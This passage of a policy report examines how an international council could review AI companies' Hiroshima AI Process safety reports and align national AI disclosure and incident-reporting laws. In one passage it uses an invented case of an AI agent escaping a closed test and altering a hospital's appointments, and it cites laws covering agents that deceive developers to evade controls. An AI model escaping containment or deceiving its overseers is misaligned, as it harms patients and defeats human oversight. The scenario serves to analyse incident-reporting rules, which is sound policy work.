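*Confidential annexes* would give the council more information. A company might publish its usual report and send the council a supplement with, for example, the number of days outside testers had and their results. The company would still choose what to include, and a detailed annex could make an important omission harder to notice. It would help if the council published a list of the topics each annex covered, without the details, so that outsiders could ask why something was missing.

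With *secure reading*, a few reviewers would see internal records on a locked system or at the company's office and take no copies. The EU panel has similar rules. Its readers must declare that they will use the documents only for the stated purpose and describe how they will protect them, and their access expires after a set time. These limits reduce leaks but make collective decisions harder. If three people have read the documents and the panel needs 31 votes to issue an alert, at least 28 votes must come from members relying on a colleague's account. A small council would have less of this problem, since two readers could brief ten others in detail.

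The AI Office may want to examine companies more closely. In November 2026 it asked for experts' views on "embedded evaluations" of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants*. Presumably, evaluators would work inside a company for a time. A council of part-time members couldn't do that, but it could use the results. It may also be able to use auditors' work. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), American officials said in December that companies that had signed a government accord on AI, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, had agreed to hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by the end of 2026. If each auditor published a short statement naming what they had checked, the council would have much less need to see the records.

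Companies have legitimate trade secrets, such as training methods that a rival could copy, but they also have an interest in calling embarrassing facts secret. A post on the Oxford Faculty of Law Blogs (2025) argues that under the AI Act, a company can often obstruct access merely by asserting confidentiality, while regulators may disclose information only where "strictly necessary", a standard the Act doesn't define. A council could reverse the burden by asking companies to explain what harm publishing each withheld passage would cause. It couldn't force them to answer, but it could report "cannot tell, because the company withheld the evidence" instead of just "cannot tell", so that readers would know why it reached no conclusion.

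**Security-sensitive findings.** The council should not publish methods that could cause serious harm, such as a reliable way to get a model to help make a pathogen, and it probably shouldn't hold copies of them either. A government safety institute with cleared staff could keep the details, confirm to the council that the test took place, and report how the company responded. The public would learn that the problem existed, and might learn the method much later, once nobody could use it.

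Governments and companies have started to accept this kind of split. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), seven companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, supported independent evaluations at a meeting called by President Macron of France in November 2026. The non-sensitive results would go into a public directory. The French announcement included no timetable or sanctions. The directory would be a useful source for a council if someone other than the developer decides what counts as sensitive.

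### Competition law and disclosure duties

Seating rival companies on the same council creates a legal risk. In the EU and the United States, competitors may not agree to fix prices or limit what they sell, and exchanging sensitive commercial plans can break the law even without a formal agreement. An AI company's planned release dates, computing budget and prices would all be sensitive, and a detailed safety file can reveal at least the first two.

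The taskforce of Code signatories has already discussed a subject close to this line. At its July 2026 meeting it examined "marginal-risk clauses", which cover what a developer might do to its own safety measures if competitors release more capable but possibly unsafe models, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. The AI Office insisted that companies use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances. If companies went beyond discussing clauses and agreed at a meeting that they would all hold back their next models for three months, a competition authority might see a cartel, even if safety was the motive and an official chaired the meeting.

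The precautions are fairly simple. Company members should never see another company's annex. Council staff could combine figures so that no reader can identify one firm's, and publish them to everyone at once. A lawyer could check agendas beforehand and stop any discussion that strays into companies' future plans. If the council concluded that a coordinated delay was necessary, it should say so publicly and leave governments to arrange it.

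Government members could also expose the council's confidential files to public requests. Many countries have laws that let anyone request documents from a ministry. If a government member emailed a confidential annex to a colleague, a journalist or a rival company could ask for the ministry's copy. Such laws usually exempt trade secrets, but officials or a court decide whether the exemption applies, so the council couldn't promise a company that its file would stay secret. National access laws don't bind the OECD, an international organisation, so it could keep the files and let members read them without copying them.

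That solution would also take away one way for the public to find out how the council works, so the council would need its own publication rule. The EU panel's rule is a decent starting point because it requires publication of the panel's opinions and its members' names, CVs and interests. One of its exceptions, for the "strategic interests of the Union", is too broad to copy, because a government could use similar wording to hide almost any criticism of a company it wanted to protect.

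### What others could do instead

A council could leave some of the work to other bodies. For the Hiroshima reports, Ema and colleagues proposed that safety institutes advise, public authorities police deception, and civil society expose false claims.

The institutes would hold advisory sessions with companies before and after they file, provide templates and tutorials, and share good practice. Ema and her co-authors thought that Japan's institute, which had already published guidance on red teaming, could extend that guidance to report writing. Small firms would probably gain the most, because they seldom have a specialist who can explain a technical test in plain language. The need is real, although Ema also has a post at the Japanese institute and is partly arguing for a larger role for her own colleagues.

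An institute that helped a company write its report has a reason to think the report is good, so its staff shouldn't review that report for the council. Institutes also can't cover the whole questionnaire. When Ema and colleagues listed the technical skills that each of its seven themes requires, they left the entries for governance and incident management and for human and global interests blank. A council would need people who know how companies are run to review governance and incident management.

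Public authorities have powers a council would lack. Many countries' consumer laws ban misleading claims, and an authority can demand documents to prove that a company made one. If a council found evidence that a company had lied in its report, it could refer the case to an authority instead of ruling on it. This would only work for claims specific enough to check.

Civil society groups, journalists and academics can test released models, interview former employees and publish what they find. They can't read a confidential annex, but they can discover that a company's report contradicts how its product behaves. A council should publish an address where people can send such evidence, and it should be required to respond. The OECD similarly invites outside submissions for its bribery reviews.

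The Tokyo scheme gives no one the job of reading every report and judging its quality. A council could do this. Institutes would hear from companies that asked for help, authorities would act when they suspected deception, and campaigners would look at whichever companies interested them. An inadequate but unremarkable report from a medium-sized company could escape the notice of all three.

### A model charter (illustration only)

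The OECD hosts the council, but the council's chair hires its staff and publishes its findings without the OECD's approval. Twelve paid reviewers serve in a personal capacity for three years. A committee with one nominee each from governments, companies, civil society and researchers selects them after an open call. Reviewers may not work for, hold shares in or have a contract with an AI company during their term or in the six months before and after it, and the council publishes all their interests. A forum of 24 members, six from each group, meets three times a year and must approve the checklist by a two-thirds vote that includes at least half of each group. Civil society members receive a daily fee. Two reviewers without a conflict of interest read each report, and a majority of all such reviewers settles any disputed verdict. The company may correct facts and add a reply but may not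 veto the result. Governments pay into a common fund for three years at a time, and no country supplies more than a fifth of it. Every review starts from the public report. If a frontier developer agrees, two reviewers also read internal evidence on a secure system and take no copies. Each published verdict states whether it depends on evidence that the public can't see, and the council records when a company refuses access. Safety institutes hold dangerous details, and company members never see a rival's files. The council refers suspected deception to the public authorities.

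## How could a council's findings change questionnaires, codes and national laws?

In 2026, the OECD found that only eight of 26 organisations with AI agents described assessing the whole system. A review council that had found this and wanted the other 18 to describe such assessments could ask the OECD to change the questionnaire, the G7 to amend the Code of Conduct, or governments to change their laws. The OECD took almost 16 months to replace its first questionnaire, and the G7 does not appear to have amended the Code since 2023. Laws often take years to change, but only a law can compel a company that ignores both the questionnaire and the Code.

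### From version 1 to version 2.0

Version 1 had drawn complaints that roles were unclear, that it burdened small firms and that readers couldn't compare reports. Bogen and colleagues asked for a mix of structured and open questions, clear guidance on which questions apply to whom, and possibly a separate "HAIP-lite" form for organisations that struggle with the full one. *From “black box AI” to operational AI transparency*, an OECD blog post that gives only its authors' views, called for the scheme to cover agents and the whole supply chain.

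The OECD then ran its pilot with participants including model developers, application developers and deployers (organisations that put AI systems to use), and released the new form in May 2026. Yasushi Masaki, the OECD's deputy secretary-general, said the changes should encourage smaller firms with fewer resources to take part, according to Alliancy's *Hiroshima AI cherche encore ses locuteurs pour devenir un standard mondial*.

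| Complaint or request | What the OECD changed | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Companies didn't know which role to answer in | They must tick a role, and icons mark the questions that suit it | Which models or products an answer covers |
| Questions invited a bare "yes" | Lists of practices to tick, most with a follow-up in free text | Test results, and how long the tests took |
| Small firms lacked staff and information | "Not applicable" boxes, and boxes for security duties that a supplier handles under contract | A shorter form for small firms |
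| The form hardly covered agents | A question about agents, and agent items in other questions | A box for assessing the whole system |
| Readers couldn't tell what outsiders had checked | No change | Which answers an auditor has reviewed, and when |

The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* has 31 numbered questions, down from 39, but it also has 43 lettered follow-ups, many of which apply only to companies that ticked a particular box.

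The paths for different roles also overlap heavily. Going by the icons, the OECD recommends 30 of the 31 questions to model developers, 30 to application developers and 22 to deployers. A hospital that uses a bought-in chatbot can therefore skip questions such as where the training data came from, which saves it work. But a start-up with eight employees that builds applications gets almost the same form as Microsoft. The field for an organisation's size is optional, so a council comparing small firms with each other might have to look up some of the sizes itself.

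Version 2.0 made companies' answers easier to compare, probably with little loss of detail. Readers can now count the organisations that use outside red teams, but a company whose outside testers had one afternoon ticks the same box as one whose testers had a month. Version 1 left room to explain the difference, though few companies used it. Some questions in version 2.0 also call for more detail. Question 2A, for example, covers who has the authority to release a system, what evidence they need and who must sign off, which is much of what Bogen and colleagues wanted to know about decisions.

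Unlike open questions, lists suggest the answers. Question 2 offers more than 15 ways of finding risks, and a company that has tried one of them once may feel entitled to tick it. The free-text answers are the only check on this, so a council should read them alongside the list and note any ticked box that has no explanation.

### What a council would have added

The OECD credits "stakeholder feedback" and the pilot for version 2.0, but that doesn't explain why it added agents and not audits. A council could have published each change it wanted, with the number of reports that supported it, and asked the OECD to give a reason for accepting or rejecting each one. The OECD would still have made the decisions, and companies and campaigners could have seen who asked for each change.

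People who had to judge the answers would probably also have noticed some oddities in the questions. Questions 5 and 25 both ask which international standards an organisation uses, although interviewees had already complained that version 1 was repetitive. One of the copyright safeguards a company can tick is that its AI training is "a non-consumptive use of any underlying data". That is closer to a legal argument for using copyrighted work without permission than to a safeguard, and a council member from a writers' or artists' group would probably have objected.

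The OECD can change the questionnaire quickly when it has a text to copy from. Question 20 asks whether companies publish statistics on how people use their AI, and question 2 has a box for tests in under-represented languages. According to the OECD's notes, both come from voluntary commitments companies made at the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, only three months before the new form came out. The OECD could just as easily add a box that reads "assesses the model together with its tools, data, memory and connected systems".

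However, frequent changes would make it harder to follow a company over time. Bogen and colleagues suggest a stable core with parts that the OECD can update separately. A council could then propose changes to the questions on agents every year and leave the core alone for several years.

### Amending the Code of Conduct

The G7 promised to review and update the Code, but it set no procedure, timetable or voting rule. In practice the digital ministers would negotiate a new text and the leaders would endorse it, as they did in 2023. Every G7 government and the EU would have to agree. The G7 would also want to keep the support of the Friends Group, which has 57 countries and one region, according to Bogen and colleagues. Any of these governments could propose an amendment, but a council could only recommend one.

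So far, the governments have allowed the questionnaire to change but have not revised the Code. The OECD still bases the questionnaire on the Code's original 11 actions, which the G7 wrote before agents were common, and none of them is specifically about agents. A company that ticks "not currently implemented" for its controls on agents therefore discloses a gap without clearly departing from the Code.

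A council could recommend adding a sentence like this to action 1: "Where a system can act on its own, organisations should assess the model together with the tools, data and other systems it can reach, before release and after any significant change to them." The 2026 reports support this amendment fairly well, because most organisations with agents already have specific practices for identifying agents' risks, and the eight that assess the whole system include a firm with fewer than ten employees.

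These organisations all volunteered to report, so they may not be typical. But the amendment would only ask companies to do what others like them already do, and the word "should" would keep it voluntary. Reopening the Code would let any government ask to drop existing items. If governments wanted to avoid that, the G7 could instead ask the OECD to publish the sentence as guidance on action 1.

### What national laws require

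Some governments already make AI companies disclose part of what the Hiroshima questionnaire covers.

| Law | Status in early December 2026 | What companies must publish | What authorities receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Duties for general-purpose models since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | A summary of training data; signatories of the Code of Practice also publish short versions of their safety documents where that helps to reduce risk | Technical documents on request; incidents involving the most capable models; signatories' full safety frameworks and model reports |
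| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Large developers' safety frameworks; a report with each new frontier model | Incidents; large developers' summaries of the risks of using their models internally |
| New York's RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | Much the same as in California | Much the same, with a shorter deadline for incidents |
| Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | In force from January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Much the same, plus a redacted audit report | Much the same, plus the audit report |
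| Japan's AI Promotion Act | Fully in force since September 2025 | Nothing compulsory | Nothing routine; companies must try to cooperate with government measures |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | In force since January 2026, with a grace period of at least a year for fines | Notices and labels for users of generative and high-impact AI | Results of safety measures for models trained with very large amounts of computing power |

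The American laws are closest in content to the Hiroshima questionnaire. Before releasing a model in California, a developer must publish its intended uses, its restrictions and a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. New York's governor signed the final RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. It puts the heaviest duties on large developers but requires every frontier developer to publish transparency reports, according to the law firm Davis Polk. A law that Illinois's governor signed on 6 July goes further by requiring large developers to hire an independent party to audit their compliance every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

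A council's recommendation on assessing agents could enter official guidance in Japan or South Korea sooner than it could enter a statute. Japan's AI act has no penalties, but it directs the government to draw up guidelines that reflect international norms, and ministries can revise them without going back to parliament. Japan also supplied more of the first Hiroshima reports than any other country, so its officials have many examples to draw on. In South Korea, many details are in a decree that the government can amend on its own.

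From 2028, New York's law requires the state office in charge to send the governor and legislative leaders a yearly report that includes any changes it recommends to the act, according to the insurance publisher IRMI. A council could also send its findings to that office in time for each report.

### The American dispute over state law

The state laws may not last in their present form. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). That December, President Trump signed an executive order creating a task force to challenge such laws in court and denying some broadband money to states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement arguing that federal rules override some state laws. But neither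 the order nor the policy statement is an act of Congress (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

The most relevant bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026. It would require incident reports, yearly audits and published safety frameworks nationwide, and bar states from adding duties in these areas. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of those the bill would displace.

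On 19 November, Trahan published a revised outline under which federal law would override only weaker state laws. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), and Democrats will control both chambers from January. In the United States, a council formed in 2027 could therefore have to advise one federal department instead of three state governments, or to advise all four.

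### One incident under several laws

Incident reporting is a good test of what a council could align, because most of these governments want the same basic facts. The rules for frontier developers differ as follows.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental rights; under the Code of Practice, also serious cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay"; for signatories, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
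| California | Catastrophic harm; stolen weights or loss of control that causes death or injury; deception of the developer that materially raises catastrophic risk | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York, from 2027 | A list close to California's | 72 hours | The state office in charge of the act |
| Illinois, from 2027 | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | The state |
| South Korea | No duty to report single incidents; developers of the largest models must have a system for monitoring and responding to them | None in the act | The science ministry receives results of safety measures |
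| Japan | None | None | None |

In the three American states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must give warning within 24 hours. In California and New York, the warning goes to whichever authority fits the danger, such as the police. The 72-hour figure for Illinois comes from Developments Today's *Illinois is moving to set a state baseline for frontier model oversight*, which described the bill before the governor signed it.

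The OECD published a common reporting framework for AI incidents in February 2025. Its 29 criteria, seven of them compulsory, cover matters such as what happened, how severe the harm was and what kind of system was involved. The OECD calls an event an *incident* if an AI system led to harm and a *hazard* if it could plausibly have done so. The framework doesn't set a deadline for reports or specify who should receive them, because the OECD designed it for countries to fit into their own rules.

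In an invented case, a developer in California discovers at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027 that an agent has escaped from a closed test, entered a hospital group's network and changed some appointments. Staff shut the agent down within an hour, and nobody is hurt. The developer sells its models in every place listed in the table and has signed the EU's Code of Practice.

In California, the developer probably has nothing to report. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), another law firm. Otherwise, the developer would have to report the escape only if the agent had deceived its makers to get around their controls, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The result is likely to be the same in New York. In the EU, the break-in would probably be a serious cybersecurity breach, so the developer should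 report it to the AI Office within five days, by Saturday 6 March. The OECD would class the event as a hazard, or as an incident if the altered appointments count as harm.

Now suppose that a changed appointment delayed an operation, a patient was injured, and the developer knew this on Monday morning. The report to California would be due by 16 March, but those to New York and Illinois would be due by 9 a.m. on Thursday 4 March. The EU's five-day limit for the breach would still apply, or a two-day limit if the hospital's services had suffered serious and irreversible disruption. The developer would have to report one event to four authorities, and under the two-day limit the first report would be due on Wednesday.

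The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* bill (2026) would treat loss of control of a frontier model, or unauthorised access to its weights, as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt. This is the better rule for agents, because other developers and regulators could learn from an escape that did no damage. A council that had found few companies assessing their agents' surroundings would have good grounds to recommend the same rule to California and New York.

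### What a shared template could fix

| Difference | Would a shared template remove it? |
|---|---|
| Names and order of the fields | Yes |
| Categories of harm and severity | Mostly, if each law's own test sits beside the shared category |
| Format for corrections and updates | Yes |
| Whether an escape without injury counts | No, because the definition is in the law |
| Deadlines | No, although a company can meet all of them by filing at the earliest one |
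| Who receives the report | No, unless the law lets one authority accept a report made to another |
| Secrecy, and who may pass the report on | No |

A template would take care of much of the paperwork. California and New York require the same four things: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the event involved internal use of a model. The OECD's framework already has room for the date and the description. An extra page for each jurisdiction could cover the legal reasons and internal use.

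Passing reports between countries would be harder. SB 53, as published on the legal database Counsel Stack, lets California send incident reports to its legislature, its governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. The list doesn't include foreign regulators, so the AI Office in Brussels would have to get the facts from the company. New York's office may pass reports to "other governmental entities", which might include foreign ones.

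A council would not see the reports. CalMatters (2025) notes that the public can't obtain them through records requests, and that the versions lawmakers receive may have trade secrets redacted. California will publish anonymous totals every year from 2027, and New York from 2028. If both states sorted their totals by the OECD's categories, a council could add them together and compare them with what companies tell the OECD. The two state offices could probably agree to use those categories without a new law.

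### Giving a review legal weight

Governments have several ways to make companies take notice of a council that has no powers. One is to make filing compulsory, as da Mota and colleagues suggested. A company could then no longer escape a poor review by leaving. But this wouldn't make anyone follow the council's advice, and lawyers would probably write shorter, more cautious answers than the engineers and policy staff who volunteered. A government could also require companies to reply in writing to the council's recommendations within, say, six months. A company could still reject every recommendation, but it would have to give its reasons.

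Governments can also set conditions when they buy or fund AI. Bogen and colleagues suggest that a meaningful Hiroshima report could count in a company's favour in procurement, partnership and funding decisions. A health ministry choosing a supplier could ask for a current report and the company's reply to the council's last review. This would need no new industry-wide duty, and the FRONTIER Act would leave states free to set such rules for their own purchases. EU procurement law is stricter, because award criteria must relate to what the authority is buying, and a company's general policies don't count. A report about the model being offered would therefore be more useful there than one about company-wide practice.

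The third tool is to let one report satisfy several regulators, and SB 53 already has a version of it. California's emergency office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with incident rules that are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" its own. A developer that declares it will follow the federal rule then counts as complying with California's, but if it breaks the federal rule, it also violates the state's. New York has the same arrangement but also requires copies of the federal reports. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, Illinois will accept a federal standard only if it also matches the state's requirements on risk assessment and independent audits.

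These clauses cover only federal rules, so states could not use them to directly accept a report made to the OECD or the EU. But if a federal department issued guidance that used the OECD's template and a 15-day deadline, California could designate it without passing a new law. For New York, the guidance would have to match the state's 72-hour deadline. European lawmakers would have to write a similar clause before the AI Office could treat an American report as fulfilling a European duty.

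Finally, a law can refer to a standard instead of listing every requirement. Under the AI Act, companies that follow an official European standard are presumed to comply with the duties it covers. The FRONTIER Act would require each large developer to explain how it builds "widely-accepted national, international, and industry approaches" into its safety framework. A council's report on good practice might qualify once enough companies and governments used it, but its newest recommendations would not yet be widely accepted. A standards body could help by turning those recommendations into a formal standard, as happened with the climate task force's work.

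### Would alignment settle on the weakest rule?

A government that wants common rules can easily get them by weakening its own. New York offers some evidence of this. When the state aligned its RAISE Act with California's law, it cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. It also adopted California's definition of a large developer, which requires annual revenue above $500 million. A council that kept recommending common rules could give governments a respectable reason to weaken theirs.

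A federal law could also stop states from setting stricter rules. An earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have suspended for three years many state laws on how companies build AI models. Brad Carson, who heads the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the draft would turn the existing state floor into "a federal ceiling".

The record since then is mixed. New York lowered its penalties but kept a 72-hour deadline, a fifth as long as California's. Illinois then adopted much of both laws and added compulsory audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as "substantially harmonized" and in effect a national standard, since leading developers operate in all three states. Having similar rules didn't stop Illinois from raising them. But three American states with Democratic governors are easier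 to align than the G7, where Japan has no compulsory disclosure.

The safer course is to align the form of disclosures and leave each country free to demand more. California's clause does this by accepting another rule only if it is at least as strict. A council could apply the same principle by publishing, next to each item in its template, the strictest version already in force anywhere. For incident deadlines, that would be New York's 72 hours or the EU's two days, depending on the harm. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, wants Congress to do something similar by finding the strongest state protections and matching them (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

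At the same event, Matt Schruers of the Computer and Communications Industry Association reasonably countered that companies need one national approach, and that inconsistent rules cost small businesses the most. If every government may add to a common minimum, companies still have to follow all the additions. But the frontier laws mostly place little burden on small firms, because the heaviest duties fall on developers with very large revenues. A common template would remove much of those developers' duplicate paperwork, but they would still need legal advice on which deadline comes first.

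## Who might set up a council, and what stands in the way?

Since da Mota and colleagues asked the G7 for a review council, ministers, company executives and academics have proposed several other bodies. None would publicly assess each company's safety disclosures. Most would test AI models or set standards instead.

| Plan (2026) | Who backs it | What it would review | Status in early December |
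|---|---|---|---|
| Forum for common standards (June) | OpenAI, and by its account many of the leaders at Evian | Nothing directly; it would agree on standards for advanced models | Talks only |
| US standards body (July) | Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind | AI companies, if it worked like its model in finance | Proposal |
| Technology stability board (September) | Canada | Models before release | Talks with G7 and G20 ministers |
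| White House accord (29 September) | President Trump and six companies | Each company's internal controls | In progress, without legal force |
| G7 chair's statement (20 October) | France, as chair of the digital ministers | Nothing yet; it lists existing work to build on | A high-level group is one option |
| Paris call (9 November) | Six countries, ten companies, four civil society groups | Frontier models, under a common framework | Signed, with no timetable |
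| International AI agency | Finland, Norway and more than 20 other countries | Frontier models before release | Proposal |
| Standards body like the FATF (December) | Robert Trager of Oxford University | Governments' rules for AI companies | Proposal |

### Borrowing from finance

On 17 June 2026, AI executives had lunch with the leaders at the G7 summit in Evian, France. Semafor reported that they discussed an international forum, possibly under American leadership, that would set global standards for advanced models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had suggested the idea. His colleague Chris Lehane told reporters that countries and companies were "coalescing" around it, and that he hoped standards would help countries keep their access to frontier models. An OpenAI official said that Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, had likened the forum to the Financial Stability Board (FSB),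 which Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018. Both accounts come from OpenAI, which proposed the forum, so there may have been less agreement at the lunch than they suggest.

Carney made the comparison publicly in September. A week later his AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he had talked to G7 counterparts about a "technology stability board", according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. The board would evaluate models before release to make sure they work as intended. Solomon had also raised AI safety with G20 ministers, but nobody had launched or announced such a board.

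The name is a little misleading, because the FSB coordinates regulators and doesn't inspect banks itself. A board that tested every frontier model would need engineers, computing power and access to unreleased models, so it would be a much bigger undertaking than either the FSB or a review council.

A closer copy of the FSB would at first have few national rules to compare. Andrew Bailey, who chairs the FSB, warned G20 finance ministers and central bankers that many jurisdictions have no protocols for developing, releasing and deploying frontier models, according to Mediafax's *Inteligența artificială avansată amenință stabilitatea financiară globală, avertizează șeful Băncii Angliei*. A council that read company reports could start with the ones already on the OECD's register.

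Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed in July a US standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation, supervised by a federal regulator, that writes rules for American brokerage firms, inspects their records and can fine or expel them. A review council would find the power to inspect records very useful. But FINRA has that power because firms generally can't sell securities to the public without joining, whereas American companies don't need a licence to release an AI model. Unless a law made membership compulsory, a company could leave an AI version of FINRA as easily as it can leave the Hiroshima scheme.

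The White House accord is a small step toward a review council. According to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI signed it with Trump. Each company is to set up internal controls, hire an external auditor, and have a committee of its board read the auditors' reports. Trump suggested that about ten people would oversee the arrangement. Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, adds that the companies promised to meet regularly to set best practices. She calls the use of outside assessors a shift because officials had distrusted safety reviewers with ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often favour slowing AI down.

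Tom Wheeler objects that the companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight (Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*). This is the main difference between the accord and a council. An auditor hired by a company will report to its board, and the public may see nothing. The accord could still help a council, though. CNA reported that at a meeting on 3 December, the companies committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. If they published those standards, a council could judge each company against the industry's own benchmark.

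### The October statement and the Paris call

The G7's digital ministers met online on 20 October under France's presidency. According to 春夏冬's account of the chair's statement, based on the Japanese government's provisional translation, the ministers wanted a coordinated approach to understanding and sharing information about the risks and incidents of frontier models. France listed existing work they could use: the network of AI safety and security institutes, the international and European standards bodies, the OECD's working party on AI governance, and the Hiroshima Reporting Framework.

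The G7 already handles AI security through its digital, cybersecurity, finance and foreign policy channels. The optional high-level group would connect them in a serious, fast-moving event. It would presumably consist of officials, and nothing suggests that it would read company reports or include researchers or campaigners.

Progress has been slow even on methods. In May the ministers agreed to hold further talks on a mutual understanding of risk assessment frameworks, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *G7 nations agree first-ever joint approach to protecting children online*. In October they agreed only to consider common methods for assessing AI risks, as Jiji Press' *G7 Ministers Vow Closer Cooperation on AI Safety* reported. But the ministers now have a text that treats the Hiroshima reports as useful material, and asking somebody to evaluate the reports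 would be a fairly short step.

The Paris call contains firmer promises but has fewer governments behind it. President Macron gathered about 50 people in Paris and online on 9 November. He wrote afterwards that he had secured commitments "from everyone", according to NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026). The official text, which Canada published as the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), has a shorter list:

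- **Countries:** Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway
- **Companies:** Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia
- **Civil society and research groups:** LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and the French think tank Ifri

Only two of the seven G7 countries have signed the call. The leaders of Japan, the United Kingdom and Sierra Leone took part in the meeting, as did the US Treasury secretary, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), but their countries did not sign that day. Germany, Italy and the EU did not sign either, nor did Google, Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer. The call remains open, so some of them may sign later. Libnanews reported that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the meeting that states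 could take different approaches to monitoring models, which may hint at why Japan held back.

The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format in a shared public repository, which could include red-teaming protocols, risk assessments and stress test results. This would help a council a great deal, because the Hiroshima reports have included few test results. A reviewer could then read a company's description of its testing next to the results.

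ABC Color also describes a plan for governments to open secure, confidential channels for whistleblowers. These might be more valuable to a council than the repository, because an employee can say that a safeguard in the company's report doesn't exist. But the council would need the governments to pass on what they learned, and the reported commitments don't include that.

Signing is easier than reporting. Mistral AI signed the Paris call without having filed the Hiroshima report it had promised.

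### Choosing a host

The **OECD** has the strongest practical case for setting up a council. It already collects the reports, has staff who know the companies, and has run reviews of its members' anti-bribery laws for decades. However, it has told companies that it won't judge what they file, and some might feel tricked if it started judging them after they had joined. Member governments would also have to agree to the change, normally by consensus, so a single member, such as the United States, could block it.

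The **G7** could announce a council but has nobody to run one. The timing is also bad because, by the usual rotation, the United States takes over the presidency from France in January 2027, and Trump said on the day of the White House accord that he would not support calls for "guardrails" on AI. The G20 may be a better sponsor next year. Britain will hold its presidency, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants AI at the forefront of the agenda, according to Libnanews. The G20 also includes China.

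The **network of institutes** (the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science) would make a good technical adviser to a council but a poor host. It brings together government bodies that test AI systems, and both the October statement and the Paris call give it a part in future work. Its members probably understand tests of dangerous abilities better than anyone outside the companies. They also cooperate in pairs without waiting for a common plan. Canada and Britain, for example, renewed their partnership on AI security on 13 October, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026). But the network includes only governments, so it isn't multi-stakeholder, and it would need outside help with questions on governance. The institutes also rely on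 companies for early access to models, which gives them a reason to avoid harsh public verdicts.

A **new body** would not be bound by the OECD's promise to companies, and it could admit countries outside the G7. Trager makes the most detailed case for one in *Foreign Affairs*, which also appears in Greek translation on the news site Zougla (Trager (2026), in *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*). His model is the FATF, the anti-money-laundering body that the G7 created with a short paragraph in a summit declaration. Trager thinks governments could set up an AI equivalent within months. It would write safety standards, certify countries whose laws meet them and flag those whose laws don't. Members would then trade AI technology only with certified countries.

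Such a body may well be quick to set up, but it would probably take longer to become effective. The FATF did not publish its first blacklist until 11 years after its founding. Trager's proposed body would also examine governments instead of companies. Its staff could check whether American law requires incident reports, but they would not review Anthropic's incident procedures. A review council could examine those procedures.

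One option lies between giving the job to the OECD and creating a new body. IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, by a former chief of staff at the OECD, cites the International Energy Agency, the FATF, and the framework through which countries negotiated a minimum corporate tax as precedents for acting fast. All three have close ties to the OECD. Like the FATF's secretariat, a review council could work from the OECD's headquarters without answering to the OECD. It would have its own charter and right to publish, and would use the OECD's register. The OECD could then keep its word to companies, because a different body would do the judging. This looks like the best available option, although the United States could still object to the OECD's involvement.

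### American control of American models

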